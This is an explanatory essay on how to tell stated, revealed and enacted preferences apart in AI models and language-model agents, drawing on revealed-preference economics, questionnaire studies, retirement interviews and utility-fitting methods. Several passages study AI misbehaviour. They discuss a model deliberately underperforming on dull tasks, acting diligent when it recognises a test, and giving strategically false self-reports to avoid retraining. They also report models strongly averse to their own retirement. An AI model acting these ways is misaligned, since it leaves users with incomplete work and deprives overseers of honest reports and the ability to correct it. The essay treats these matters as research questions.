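# Stated, revealed and enacted preferences in AI agents: how to tell them apart and when they agree

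## What it means to say that a model prefers something

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Companies train these models further to serve as assistants, and also use them to build agents, which can search, edit files and send messages with little supervision. Researchers often describe these systems as having preferences, meaning that they tend towards some tasks, answers or outcomes over others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why these preferences matter. A model may work less hard on tasks it disprefers, its preferences may conflict with its user's, and they might be a basis for claims about its welfare. Researchers gather evidence by asking models what they prefer, offering them choices and watching agents work, and the results often conflict.

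Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it would mind putting 160 names in alphabetical order, and it answers that it would be happy to. When told to pick one of two lists to sort, one with 160 names and one with 80, the assistant picks the list of 80. Later a company uses the same assistant on its customer records, and it returns a job of 160 names with eleven missing. The case is imaginary, but the choice between lists is based on an experiment in which Wang and colleagues offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same sorting task, in pairs as large as 80 words and 160.

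The friendly answer shows what the assistant says when someone asks, and an assistant trained to be obliging might say the same of almost any task. The pick shows that the assistant chose the shorter list once, perhaps only because it came first on the page. The returned file is missing eleven names, which were lost somewhere between the request and the result, and nobody yet knows why.

A **stated preference** is what a model says it wants, likes or values when asked. A **revealed preference** is a pattern that an observer infers from repeated choices in which having more of one thing means having less of another. One pick of the 80 names isn't enough evidence for such a pattern. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, ran thirty trials for each pair of lengths and shuffled the order of the two options. An **enacted preference** is a tendency that an observer infers from what a working agent system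 repeatedly does and causes, so one faulty file isn't enough evidence for it either.

"Stated" and "revealed" come from economics. "Enacted" has no settled definition, and the closest term in AI safety is "propensity". In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) use "propensity" for a system's behavioural tendencies, as distinct from its capabilities, which are what it can usually do if it tries. They add that safety depends on outcomes as well as outputs, because the harm a reply does depends on the environment in which it is used. The definition of an enacted preference includes the word "causes" for the same reason.

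### Reading preferences from choices

Economists of the early twentieth century explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a buyer gets from a good, but nobody could measure it. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Paul Samuelson (1970) complained that the theory had nearly become circular, because people were said to buy whatever gave them the most satisfaction, and the proof that it did so was that they had bought it. Once the unnecessary word "utility" was removed, he wrote, all that remained was "people do what they do". From 1938 on, he started instead with prices and purchases, which an observer can record, and asked which patterns in them would contradict the theory.

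If a shopper buys basket x at prices p when basket y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), economists say that x is revealed preferred to y. Samuelson's weak axiom requires consistency, so if she buys y on another day, at prices q, x must cost more than y that day (q·x > q·y). According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that, under a stronger axiom, choices alone imply every restriction on demand that the older theory had derived from utility. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of recorded choices, although the programme had originally set out to abolish utility. Economists now estimate such functions from people's past choices and use them to predict choices among new options.

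The function describes the shopper's choices, whether or not she has it in her head. Samuelson compared it with a physicist's account of a falling apple, whose path minimises a certain integral even though nobody thinks the apple deliberates.

Economists also had a practical reason not to rely on asking people what they prefer. People usually say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the offer is real, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. In 2001, List and Gallet pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3 on average.

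That average is easy to misread. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, reanalyzed List and Gallet's data and found that some of the conclusions about what drives the gap depended on two extreme values or on single studies. They then compiled 28 studies that used the same method for the hypothetical and the real offer. The mean ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, because a few very large ratios, up to about 25, raised the mean. The gap also grew with the sum. Their model predicts almost no gap when people name $10 and a factor of two when they name $32.50. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, covered 131 studies and found that choice experiments, in which people pick among options, helped reduce the bias, as did designs that stress that the answers have consequences.

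These findings don't automatically carry over to language models. The human experiments compare what people say with the money that changed hands, which Murphy and colleagues explicitly assume measures true value. An assistant gives up nothing by saying that it is happy to sort 160 names, and it is far from obvious what it gives up by sorting them. The human results are a reason to check a model's statements against its choices, but we can't use them to predict the size or direction of the gap.

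### What a choice leaves open

Real choices need interpreting as well. Beck repeats the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be bad at predicting what she will eat next. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) describes a man who joins a riot against the government. He evidently prefers rioting to not rioting, but he may not want a new government and may only think it dangerous to stay out of it.

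An observer cannot tell from a choice alone which combination of preference, belief, available options and ability produced it, because different combinations can lead to the same choice. This is the identification problem. Beck notes that consumer theory mostly avoids this problem by assuming that shoppers know all the relevant facts about what they buy, but that assumption is not justified for a language model.

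A little arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. Let v(n) be the value the assistant places on a correct list of n names, p(n) the chance it gives itself of getting the list right, and c whatever each name costs it in effort. It picks the shorter list when

p(80)·v(80) − 80c > p(160)·v(160) − 160c.

A large c satisfies this condition, and that would be reluctance in the ordinary sense. But suppose the assistant has no distaste for sorting (c = 0) and either list would please the user equally (v = 1 for both). If it puts its chance of success at 0.9 for 80 names and 0.7 for 160, it still picks the 80, because it expects to be more likely to make mistakes on the longer list. The choice depends on the options as much as on the assistant's beliefs. In a forced choice, which allows only the listed answers, an assistant that would rather do neither job, or that is indifferent between them,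 still has to name one.

The economist Amartya Sen, who had written on the subject since *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), took the doubt further in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. His example, which *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* takes up, is a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Her choices seem inconsistent because she picks nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, but she leaves the last apple out of politeness.

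Suppose an assistant chooses a list of 80 names over one of 160, but chooses 160 when the options are 80, 160 and 320. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. The assistant might be inconsistent, or it might be treating the options as a hint about how much work the user expects. We can't tell which from the choices alone.

Sen also objected to the word "reveal". As *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports his argument, the word presupposes an inner state to reveal, and whether behaviour expresses that state or serves some covert end is then an open empirical question. The same worry applies in AI research, where a model may recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and could choose the longer list to look diligent.

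The observer has even less evidence about why the eleven names are missing, because the company never offered the assistant a choice. The model may have cut the job short because it was reluctant to do dull work. Wang and colleagues report that many models avoid tedious work when they can choose. The model may instead have lost track of items in a long list, or the software may have cut off the reply at a length limit.

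Such caps are common. To save money, Wang and colleagues themselves stopped the models' replies on long office tasks after 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), without telling the models beforehand. Replies left unfinished because of this cap are not evidence that the models lacked effort.

The possible explanations leave somewhat different traces. A cap cuts off the end of the alphabet, possibly in the middle of a name, and raising the cap fixes the problem. Mistakes are more likely to be scattered through the list. Reluctance is the hardest to establish because it first requires evidence that the system could have completed the list. If the system never does so, even when the user asks it to count the names and try again, the omissions are not evidence of what it prefers. If it succeeds only when pressed, reluctance becomes more plausible, though asking it to count would also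 help a system that is willing but careless.

### Two uses of "revealed"

Researchers who study language models have borrowed the economists' terms "stated" and "revealed" preference but don't agree on where to draw the line between them. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) define a stated preference as the general principle a model endorses, and a revealed preference as the principle implied by its decision in a concrete, hypothetical case. For instance, they ask a model whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. Then they tell it that it controls a car about to hit five pedestrians, and ask whether the car should swerve and strike someone else. They write Pr(P) for the probability that the model adopts principle P when the question has no context, and Pr(P | context) for the probability when there is a case to decide. A "preference deviation" occurs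 when the most probable principle differs between the two.

Wang and colleagues reject this use of the word. They point out that there was no car and that the model had no good reason to infer it was facing a real decision. They reserve "revealed" for choices that the model must then carry out. In their experiments, a model names its option on the first line of its reply and immediately does the work. They compare this to economics experiments that pay people according to their choices, which gives people a reason to choose what they really prefer. In this comparison, having to do the chosen task takes the place of the payment.

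The objection is sound but limited. Gu and colleagues measure whether a principle that a model endorses in general also governs its verdicts on particular cases. That is worth knowing, but a verdict on a described case is still an answer to a question. The stricter usage also has a weakness. Payment works as an incentive because people want money, but the experiment is partly meant to find out whether sorting another eighty words is at all burdensome to a model. Wang and colleagues count output tokens as "effort" only because they have no better proxy.

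We can avoid most of the disagreement by using two plainer terms. A **hypothetical choice** is a choice between described options where nothing follows for the model from choosing, as in the swerving car example. A **consequential choice** is one that the model must then carry out, or whose downsides it faces within the task, such as picking 80 names and then having to sort them. Repeated choices of either kind can support a claim about revealed preference if the options compete, but the claim is incomplete unless it specifies the kind. Consequential choices are closer than hypothetical ones to a model's behaviour at work, but that behaviour still has to be inferred from them.

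### What has the preference

So far, "the assistant" in the example has referred to several different things. The **model** is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. A **persona** is the character that developers train, or users prompt, a model to speak and act as, such as the cheerful helper who is happy to sort names. The **scaffold**, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe it as standing between the model and the world, gathering messages, files and web pages into a single input and turning the model's output into actions. An **agent system** is one or more models together with their scaffold, tools, permissions and environment.

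A preference may belong to the persona, the model or the agent system, and not to the others. "Happy to" may only reflect the persona's manners, and a prompt that asked for a surly clerk would probably change the answer without changing the model. The names missing from the sorted customer list are first of all a fact about the agent system. If the scaffold passes the list to the model in batches and drops one, the model has sorted every name it received, and its preferences don't explain the gap. You can find out which part is responsible by changing one and keeping the rest the same. If names still go missing when the same model runs in several different scaffolds, that is better evidence about the model than any number of faulty files from one scaffold.

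Persona and model are hard to separate, because a model always replies as some persona. Wang and colleagues cite recent work in which behaviour largely follows the persona a model imitates. On that view, they find it odd that models trained as helpful assistants avoid dull tasks. This may be less odd than it seems, because developers make personas out of human writing, and many people in that writing dislike dull tasks.

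A preference in this sense is a disposition, a stable tendency to choose or do one thing over another in certain circumstances, whatever kind of system has it. Philosophers of economics disagree about what else a preference involves. On the strictest version of revealed preference theory, which Beck rejects, a preference is only a pattern in choices, so it cannot explain them. Saying that a diner ordered the vegetarian dish because she prefers vegetarian dishes would mean only that she ordered it because she ordered it. Functionalists hold instead that a preference is whatever inner state plays the right causal role between a system's inputs and outputs, regardless of what the state is made of. Talk of dispositions fits either view. But the claim that the eleven names are missing *because* the system prefers short jobs requires the second kind of preference, something in the system that produces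 the omissions, and counting the omissions is not enough to show that it exists.

Neither view implies that the system has experiences. Wang and colleagues use "preference" descriptively and take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. In a 1977 passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen warned economists against confusing such matters. He wrote that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" An assistant that picks the 80 names every time is disposed to pick short lists, but its picks do not establish whether the longer list would have been bad for it in any way.

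## Asking the model: why self-reports can be steered

A **self-report** is any statement a model makes about its own preferences, states or typical behaviour, such as the assistant's statement that it would be happy to sort 160 names. The simplest way to collect self-reports is a rating scale, where the model responds to a statement with a number, such as 1 for "strongly agree" or 7 for "strongly disagree". A questionnaire combines many ratings into a score, and researchers mostly use questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. In an open interview, the model answers in its own words, and the interviewer can follow up.

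Many models won't answer questions about themselves. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) reports that models often refuse to answer questionnaires designed for humans, and uses a light role-playing prompt to get around this. When Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested questions about wellbeing, most of the commercial models declined, up to 80 to 100% of the time. They continued with four models that would answer, so their results describe only models whose training left them willing to talk about themselves.

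### Interviews before retirement

Anthropic interviews its Claude models before it retires them. The company's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes one or more sessions in which it asks a model about its development and use, and records any preferences the model has about future models. Anthropic keeps the record along with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), but it did not promise to act on those preferences. In the pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement, but it asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a model that is about to be retired. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

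Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model said it was at peace with its retirement and would like to keep sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed enthusiastically. The company promised to post the model's essays unedited every week for at least three months, but kept the right to veto them. It also kept the model available to paying users.

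Anthropic warns that the context, the model's trust in the company and its confidence that the interview is legitimate can all bias these answers. For example, the model asked for an outlet, but its interviewers suggested the blog, and its agreement is weaker evidence of a preference than an unprompted request for a blog would have been. Anthropic's list of retirements gives February 19, 2026 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and shows Claude Haiku 3 as due to retire on April 20. The company does not appear to have published interviews with any of these three models.

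Other interviewers get different answers. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay written for the research group Anima Labs, reports that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that newer models are much less so. Neither interviewer is neutral, since Anima Labs objects to the way companies retire models and Anthropic says it can't afford to stop. A model that picks up on what its interviewer hopes to hear could give both sets of answers. But the models themselves may also differ, since Anthropic has described the answers of only two.

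### Wording, order and scale

Even mundane details, such as the order of the options and the language of the question, affect a model's answers. To offset the effect of order, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave their models every item twice, with the scale running from high to low and then from low to high, and averaged the two answers. Averaging balances out the bias but also hides it. A model that always picks the first option on a six-point scale will answer 6 and then 1, and its average of 3.5 looks like a moderate opinion. People who speak several languages well usually get consistent results across them, but *AIPsychoBench* found that language substantially influenced models' scores.

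A less obvious problem is that a model can often tell what an item is supposed to measure. Song and colleagues tested eight open models with two families of questionnaire. The Portrait Values Questionnaire covers ten basic values, such as benevolence and power, and the Big Five Inventory covers five personality traits. An item about having "a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. When the researchers asked models whether an item matched the definition of a value or trait, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was between 0.69 and 0.83, depending on the questionnaire. The average was 0.09 for realistic exchanges that people had linked to the same values and traits.

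Song and colleagues then rewrote 84 items to make their purpose less obvious. Instead of calling someone talkative, for example, an item described a person who keeps talking after everyone else has run out of things to say. They measured the share of the variation in a model's answers that depended on which trait or value an item belonged to. Researchers often take a high share as a sign of stable dispositions, because it means the model answers all the items on one trait alike. On the personality items, the share fell from 0.49 to 0.24, with drops in all eight models. On the values items, it fell less, from 0.53 to 0.43, with drops in five of the eight models, which could be chance (p = 0.078).

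About half of the apparent consistency in personality depended on the models recognising the wording. With rewritten items, their answers were less consistent but closer to their behaviour in realistic exchanges. If the new items were just worse measures, they would make anyone's answers less consistent, but they shouldn't bring those answers closer to behaviour.

Song and colleagues measured that behaviour with 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, which linked many of the replies to particular values and traits. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, and used the results to rank the model's values and traits. The two values questionnaires gave similar rankings, as did the two personality questionnaires, with average correlations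 of 0.74 and 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. The correlations with the rankings based on replies were only 0.31 and 0.28 for the values questionnaires, and 0.26 and 0.11 for the personality questionnaires.

For people, questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods measure at least partly related things. Still, the contrast between the methods makes the models look more faulty than they are. Even when the researchers used people's ratings of the replies, values explained only 0.084 of the variation, against 0.023 with no structure, so we shouldn't expect replies to divide as neatly as questionnaire items. The replies were also fixed in advance, and a model writing freely might produce none of them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) avoided that limit by letting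 25 models write their own advice, and also found that self-reported values predicted it poorly.

### One wellbeing questionnaire in six versions

Tagliabue and Dung tested whether a model's answers to the same question stay consistent when the context changes. They used the Ryff scale, a 42-item questionnaire on autonomy, mastery of one's environment, personal growth, relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. They adapted the items that only make sense for humans, such as one about conversations with family and friends. They gave each item to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of its other answers, and told it to respond as itself and not as a persona. Half the items are reverse-scored, so a model can't get a high score by agreeing with everything. Totals range from 42 to 294, and a higher total means greater reported wellbeing.

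The researchers gave each model the plain questionnaire 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and then did the same with five altered versions. Three asked for an odd format: a reply inside a block of code, a random mathematical symbol after every sentence, or a flower emoji after every word. In the fourth, the model first had to judge whether a conversation between two anxious friends was suitable for a newspaper. The fifth added a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) that told the model to dislike cats. None of the five paraphrased the items, so this tests the effect of format and context rather than the items' wording.

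The table gives the average totals. Hermes is an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Model | Plain | Code block | Symbols | Flowers | Conversation | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 177.7 | 204.0 | 194.1 | 199.1 | 198.7 | 195.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170.3 | 190.6 | 172.2 | 175.0 | 202.2 | 198.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210.0 | 212.6 | 194.4 | none | 253.1 | 235.7 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 160.7 | 165.2 | 173.4 | 182.9 | 167.3 | 154.7 |

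Sixteen of the 19 altered averages differ significantly from the plain one. The missing figure is for Sonnet 3.7, which refused too many items when asked to add flowers but answered the same items in every other version. Asking Opus 4 to put its answer in a code block raised its total by 26 points, more than five times the standard deviation of its plain runs (the typical distance of a run from the average). The conversation between the anxious friends raised Sonnet 3.7's total by 43 points, about one point per item.

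Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the scores do not track a single stable state of welfare. But they found the answers within each version strikingly coherent, and compared the effect to nudging a radio dial and landing on another fully formed station. They suggest that a model may need some stable internal reference point to answer this coherently without remembering its earlier answers.

The plain scores are weaker evidence for that than they look. A model passed the coherence check if its answers varied little within at least four of the six parts of the scale. A model that answered 4, "neither agree nor disagree", to everything would pass with a total of 168, which is within ten points of the plain scores of Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Hermes. Tagliabue and Dung warn that models trained to express uncertainty may give artificially neutral answers. But neutrality can't explain Sonnet 3.7's score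 of 253. That score averages about 6 out of 7 per item, so the model must have agreed with most of the favourable statements about itself and rejected most of the unfavourable ones.

The researchers have more confidence in their other experiment, in which the interests that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 stated largely matched what the models chose to read.

### Personas and interviewers

The instruction to dislike cats is a very slight persona, but it moved every model's score. Song and colleagues tested fuller personas by telling seven models to answer as, for example, a young, old, left-wing or right-wing person. They then compared the change in each model's values with the way such people differ from others in the European Social Survey. A similarity of 1 means that the model's values moved in the same direction as the human difference, 0 means that the two are unrelated, and −1 means that the model's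 values moved in the opposite direction.

The average similarity was 0.60 on the longer values questionnaire, but −0.03 for the probabilities of the models' replies to users. For the right-wing persona, the two figures were 0.70 and −0.69. The questionnaire shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences. The models had evidently learned how such people describe themselves, and exaggerated it, but they didn't give advice to match. Anyone who surveyed these models in persona would greatly overestimate how well they imitate people.

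Interviewers can steer a model without assigning it a persona, by revealing their own opinions. Anthropic tests for this in automated interviews, where some interviewers ask leading questions. *Section 5*, a summary of the welfare chapter in the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that this model was the least susceptible to leading questions of seven generations and also gave the most consistent answers. A ranking among Claude models doesn't show how much a leading question can still change an answer. Measuring that would require asking the same model the same question several times, changing only the opinion the user voices.

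Even an interviewer who offers no opinion may remind the model of who is asking. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 showed the most favourable attitude of any model in Anthropic's interviews. But in ordinary use on Claude's website, only 17% of its measured affect was positive, against 26% for its predecessor, Opus 5. The two figures measure different things, since people don't usually ask an assistant about its circumstances, but they do show that an interview is a poor guide to the model's usual tone.

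### What training teaches a model to say about itself

Developers influence a model's self-reports through training, before anyone questions it. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the original values items, tuning raised the share of variation explained by which value an item was about from 0.42 to 0.61. On the rewritten items, the share stayed at 0.45. Tuning seems to have taught the models to give fitting answers when they could see which value an item was about, although with only four pairs of models the difference could be chance (p = 0.0625).

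Training also raised the questionnaire scores for socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in the replies to users, scores for those values rose in only seven and fell in five. The replies changed in much the same way from one pair of models to the next, but these changes were almost unrelated to those on the questionnaire. A developer who judged the training by the questionnaire would misjudge its effect on the advice.

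Some companies teach self-description more directly. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants them to have. A model that calls itself curious after such training may have become curious, or it may only have learned that Claude is supposed to be curious. Tagliabue and Dung make the same point about denials. If developers reward a model for saying that it can't have feelings, the denial is no evidence that it has none, and the same applies to the claims of a model trained to say that it suffers. They add that a model can also pick up these habits by training on text that another model wrote.

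Training can also change answers that nobody meant to change. Early in the training of Opus 5.5, 40% of its responses weakly supported giving it a persistent memory. Mowshowitz reports that by the end almost none supported this for its own sake, though the model still always favoured a memory that users control. It also expressed less interest in having a say in its own training, which Anthropic said it hadn't intended and couldn't explain. We can't tell from these figures which part of the training was responsible, because a company changes so much at once when it trains a new model. Researchers can test for this by training copies of one model on a single claim each, such as that it is conscious or that it isn't, and seeing which of its other answers change.

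### Unstable, scripted or deliberately false

Suppose the assistant reliably avoids long lists when it can, yet says it is happy to sort 160 names. Its answer may be unstable, scripted or deliberately false, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

An unstable answer depends on details that have nothing to do with the question. A researcher can test for this by varying those details (the order of the options, the wording, the format, what the user seems to think) and checking whether the answers differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version. Repeating one version isn't enough. Opus 4's 20 plain runs agreed closely with one another, so its wellbeing score would have looked stable from those runs alone.

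A scripted answer stays the same under all of these changes, because the assistant would say it is happy to sort names whatever its actual tendencies. A researcher can detect such an answer by changing the tendency and keeping the question the same. This could mean training one copy of the model to avoid long lists and another to seek them out, without teaching either to describe itself, and checking that both now behave as intended. If both still say they are happy to do the task, the answer carries no information about the tendency. Researchers have run similar tests of self-knowledge, which belong with the work on trained preferences. A simpler check is to ask about many tasks and see whether the assistant's stated enthusiasm varies with its behaviour.

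A scripted answer may still be true, because training could have given the assistant both the answer and a real readiness to sort names. In its report on Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic similarly says that everything it measures arises from training, but that this doesn't necessarily make it inauthentic.

To give a deliberately false answer, an assistant must have the correct one available and a reason to withhold it. Researchers can test for this by varying the reason, telling the assistant in one condition that admitting a dislike of long lists will lead to retraining, and in another that it will lead to shorter lists. If it admits the dislike only in the second, it may be answering strategically. It may also be treating each condition as a hint about what the user wants to hear, which would make the answer unstable rather than deceitful. Researchers therefore also need to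 establish that the assistant can describe its tendency correctly when nothing is at stake. Ideally, they would also find signs of the correct answer in its reasoning or internal activity while it gives a different one.

The models' own warnings don't settle which fault is present. Mowshowitz's earlier review, *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Opus 5 called its self-reports unreliable in 97% of interviews, and in 74% said it might be answering positively only because of its training. A warning repeated that often could easily be a script. Opus 5.5 warned that it would be reluctant to voice criticism of Anthropic or negative feelings about its situation, which sounds like an admission of concealment but is also a self-report. Mowshowitz expects some future Claude model to stop giving such warnings. That could mean its reports have become trustworthy, or only that training has convinced the model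 that they are.

### Whether steerable answers are worth having

Self-reports are easy to collect. Tagliabue and Dung gathered more than 21,000 answers with a set of scripts. Self-reports also cover matters that choice experiments can't, such as how a model would prefer to be retired, because nobody can let a model try several kinds of retirement and observe which one it goes back to. And some uses of self-reports don't require much evidence. For example, Sonnet 3.6's request for a standard interview protocol was sensible and easy to grant, whether or not the model wanted anything.

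Defenders of self-reports can also point out that an answer can be informative even if it is easy to steer. Rejecting all evidence that can be steered would also mean rejecting people's answers, which depend on who is asking, and models' choices and replies to users. Wang and colleagues shuffled their options because choices can be steered, and in Song and colleagues' study, the personas changed replies to users roughly half as much as they changed questionnaire answers.

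This reply is right about steering, but it assumes that there is an unsteered answer underneath. Opus 4's results make that doubtful. Its totals were between 194 and 204 on the five altered versions and 178 on the plain version, so the supposedly undisturbed answer is the outlier. There is no special reason to treat the plain version's result as the model's real opinion, because that version is just another way of asking, which researchers happened to try first.

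It also matters what steers a model's answers or choices. We expect a shopper with preferences to buy less fruit when the price goes up, and we can expect the same of a model that drops a favourite task when doing it means giving up more. But preferences don't explain why a model would report greater wellbeing inside a block of code. Irrelevant details, such as the order of options, can also change a model's choices, and this counts against the choices as evidence just as much as it does against the reports.

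Self-reports can still be useful if irrelevant changes, such as a different format, move them less than the differences one wants to measure. If a model rates one task three points above another, and changes of format move either rating by half a point, the ranking is reliable even though the exact numbers aren't. The Ryff totals fail this test as measures of how well a model is doing, because the format moves them by more than the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The rankings of values in Song and colleagues' study do better, since two questionnaires produce mostly the same rankings. They may still be scripted, though, and their weak match with the models' replies suggests that they partly are.

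Researchers can check whether a model's answer is scripted by comparing it with the model's behaviour. For preferences about retirement, there may be no behaviour to compare, and the best remaining check is to vary the interviewer. If Anthropic and Anima Labs ask the same model the same questions and it makes the same request to both, that request is less likely to reflect what either interviewer wants to hear. The model could still have learned to make the request in training.

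## Choices between described outcomes and the utilities fitted to them

Even if a language model describes every task as enjoyable, it can still choose between two tasks when a question requires it to. Psychologists and economists have long converted such choices into scores, and the same methods suit language models, which can answer thousands of these questions in a day.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. The prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers A and B. The choices were hypothetical, since choosing an outcome didn't bring it about, and Mazeika and colleagues class most of their data as stated preferences.

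### From pairs to scores

In most of the experiments, a model answered each prompt ten times with the options in one order and ten times with the options swapped. The share of the 20 answers that favour an outcome estimates the probability that the model picks it. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with random pairs, fitted provisional scores, and then concentrated on pairs with similar scores and few comparisons so far, because choices between outcomes with very different scores are easy to predict and would have added little information.

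To get from probabilities to scores, they used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of outcome i varies from one occasion to the next around an average μi, with a typical spread σi, and that the chooser picks whichever outcome happens to have the higher utility at the time. If the utilities vary independently along bell curves, then

P(i over j) = Φ((μi − μj)/√(σi² + σj²)),

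where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A program searches for the values of μ and σ that make the recorded picks most likely. The average μi is the **fitted utility** of outcome i. Only differences between scores matter, so any outcome can serve as the zero.

Suppose every σ is 1, a simplification that *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also uses, and a model picks a horse over a kayak in 14 of 20 trials and a fall in poverty over the kayak in 19 of 20. Since Φ(0.524) = 0.70, the horse scores 0.524 × √2 = 0.74 above the kayak. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, the fall in poverty scores 2.33 above it. These scores predict that the model will pick the fall in poverty over the horse, a choice it hasn't made yet, with probability Φ((2.33 − 0.74)/√2) = 0.87, or about 17 times in 20.

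If it does, one scale describes all three choices. If it picks the horse 15 times instead, its ranking is still consistent, but no set of scores with equal spreads reproduces the results. A cycle, in which the model prefers the horse to the kayak, the kayak to the fall in poverty, and the fall in poverty to the horse, is a worse failure because it leaves the model with no ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues tested for both failures. They fitted scores to a model's choices between some pairs of outcomes, then checked how often it chose the higher-scoring outcome in pairs they had held out. They also counted cycles in sets of three outcomes. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. In models that did better on MMLU, a broad exam used to measure capability, the scores predicted held-out choices more accurately and cycles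 were rarer. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The most widely quoted results in "Utility Engineering" are exchange rates between goods. The paper fitted a curve, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, to the utility scores for N units of a good, such as lives saved in a given country, and then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives.

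Such rates are far more sensitive to errors in the fitted curves than rankings are, because of the logarithm. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their curves means a rate of ten to one. If the gap is off by 0.5, the true rate could be six to one or sixteen to one, but Japan still ranks above the United States in every case.

### A model that always picks A

In the worked example, every answer depended on the outcomes. Models also favour particular positions or labels, and a second scoring method makes this bias visible. The Bradley-Terry model gives each outcome a score s and applies a logistic function to the difference. With a position term b, the probability of picking i when it comes first is

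P(i over j) = 1/(1 + e^−(si − sj + b)),

and when i comes second, b changes sign. Here are three imaginary models choosing between the horse and the kayak:

| Model | Picks horse when listed first | Picks horse when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers the horse (difference 1) but favours the first option (b = 3) | 98% | 12% | 55% |

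As with rating scales, the average doesn't distinguish the coin-tosser from the model that always picks the first option. It also hides most of the third model's preference. Without the position bias, that model would pick the horse 73% of the time. A researcher can recover the difference of 1 by averaging the log-odds from the two orders, which are 4 and −2. This doesn't work for the model that always picks the first option, because its answers contain no information about the outcomes.

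Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's choices over the two orders in which the options could appear. They argue that a model that picks the same letter in both orders is expressing indifference that the prompt doesn't let it state. GPT-4o, for example, answered A whether $3,000 or a car came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. Averaging also improved the fitted scores' predictions of held-out choices for many models.

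The example shows that GPT-4o was reading the options. But a model with an ordinary position bias would behave the same way, answering A whenever the difference in scores is too small to outweigh the bias b. GPT-4o might mildly prefer the car to $3,000, and averaging would then show no preference.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found cases that look less like indifference. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, mostly about work and moral values, and collected 40 answers to each, half with the options in one order and half with them reversed. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time in both orders, so each option was chosen exactly 50% of the time. It gave mostly the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas when it answered with a bare letter through Anthropic's subscription client, on 39% through Anthropic's API, and on 22% with reasoning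 switched on. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share fell from 100% to 22% when the researchers changed the client and let the model reason.

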